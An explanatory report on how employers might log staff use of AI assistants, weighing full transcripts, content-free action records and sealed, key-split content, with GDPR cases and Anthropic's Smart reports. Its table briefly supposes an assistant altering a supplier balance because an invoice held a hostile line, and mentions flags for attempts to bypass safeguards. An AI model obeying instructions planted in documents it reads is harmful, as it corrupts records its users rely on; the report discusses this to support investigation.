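A finance manager may want to know why a supplier's balance changed from 4,130 to 4,310 at 10:04. The employer could have kept full prompts and screenshots, records of actions without their content, or content that stays sealed until investigators need it.

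| Design | What it can prove about the change | Whom it exposes | Who should have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and screenshots | What the clerk asked, what the statement showed, whether an invoice held a hostile line, and what the assistant entered | The clerk, the credit controller, and anyone whose message was on the screen | A few named investigators, and no line managers |
| Action records without content | That the assistant updated this supplier's entry during the November task; the ledger's own log supplies the two figures | Mainly the clerk, through times, sites and file names | Security analysts every day, and auditors on request |
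| Sealed content | The same as the full record, for the sessions that investigators open | The same people, but only in those sessions | Two people acting together, one of them independent of the clerk's managers |

The full record provides the most evidence, but it is intrusive and hard to obtain. Anthropic's transcripts leave out images, so the employer would have to run its own screen recorder, much like the one that led to a fine from CNIL. Even then, the record would not show whether the clerk had read an approval request before agreeing to it.

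Action records can reveal private information even when they omit the text of prompts. Copilot's audit log, for example, leaves out this text but names each file, and Microsoft also lists a flag for attempts to get around the assistant's safeguards. A file name such as "Grievance against finance manager" reveals the subject without anyone opening the file. The employer can replace file names with numbers in the analysts' view and store the list matching numbers to names separately.

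**How sealing could work.** Software encrypts each session's content with its own key as soon as it arrives, then splits the key between several people. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 does this with a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the software picks a random slope of 3:

y = 7 + 3x

The head of security holds the point (1, 10), the data protection officer holds (2, 13) and a works council member holds (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key, 7, where it crosses the vertical axis. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person alone cannot find the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

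To open a session, an investigator would state the incident, the period and why the action records aren't enough. For the ledger change, the request might cover only the invoice task between 9:55 and 10:10, which would exclude the question about medication. If two holders agree, the software opens that part and records who read it. The employer then tells the clerk, unless that would harm the investigation.

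Suppose 500 employees each give the assistant ten tasks on 220 working days a year, and 20 investigations each open five of them:

500 × 10 × 220 = 1,100,000 tasks

20 × 5 = 100 tasks opened, or one in 11,000

Sealing has drawbacks. Software that looks for hostile text still has to scan everything before the system seals it. Two of the three holders must be reachable when the finance manager finds a suspicious payment at 10:20. Sealing also achieves little if an administrator can fetch the same transcript through the vendor's Compliance API, so the employer has to restrict that access in the same way. The employer would probably have to build much of this itself.

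For most offices, the best arrangement is probably to use action records day to day and store sealed content for perhaps 90 days, keeping it longer only for a named case. An auditor who finds a financial error after that would have to rely on the action records and the ledger. If this arrangement is practical, it weakens the legal case for open transcripts in the EU, because an employer would find it hard to argue that they are necessary when a less intrusive design would serve the same purpose.

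### Keeping the logs to their purpose

Anthropic made Smart reports generally available on 28 October 2026. An administrator picks a team and a period, and Claude reads a sample of the team's transcripts, groups the work and calculates its cost. According to Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026), owners can also let team leads run reports on their own groups. Anthropic says the reports are not for evaluating individuals or making employment decisions.

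During the test phase, Anthropic's *Get started with smart reports* described several safeguards. The feature is off by default, and so is the option to show names. If an owner turns names on, the software logs each time a viewer reveals them. Nobody can ask the report about health, union activity or discussions of pay. Sessions that touch these topics appear only in totals, provided Claude recognises them, but the original transcripts remain available through the Compliance API.

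Hiding names also does little to conceal identities in a small team. If only one of the five people in accounts handles supplier invoices, a summary of a session about November's invoices identifies that clerk even if the report uses "User" in place of the name. Anthropic's guide mentions no minimum group size, so the employer should set one and keep session summaries from the clerk's manager.

A German employer agreed with its works council which employee data it could use to test Workday, a personnel system, but sent its parent company other data as well, including salaries and home addresses. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded one employee €200 for the loss of control over his data. An employer that reused all its employees' assistant transcripts in ways it had not agreed could face the same claim from each of them.

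Employees can discover such reuse only if they can find out what the employer holds. The GDPR lets them request a copy of their data, which should include transcripts. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as preparing a claim against an employer. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026), concludes that the Commission's proposals would weaken employees' data rights. Whatever the outcome, an employer can show each employee who has opened their records and why, without waiting for a request.
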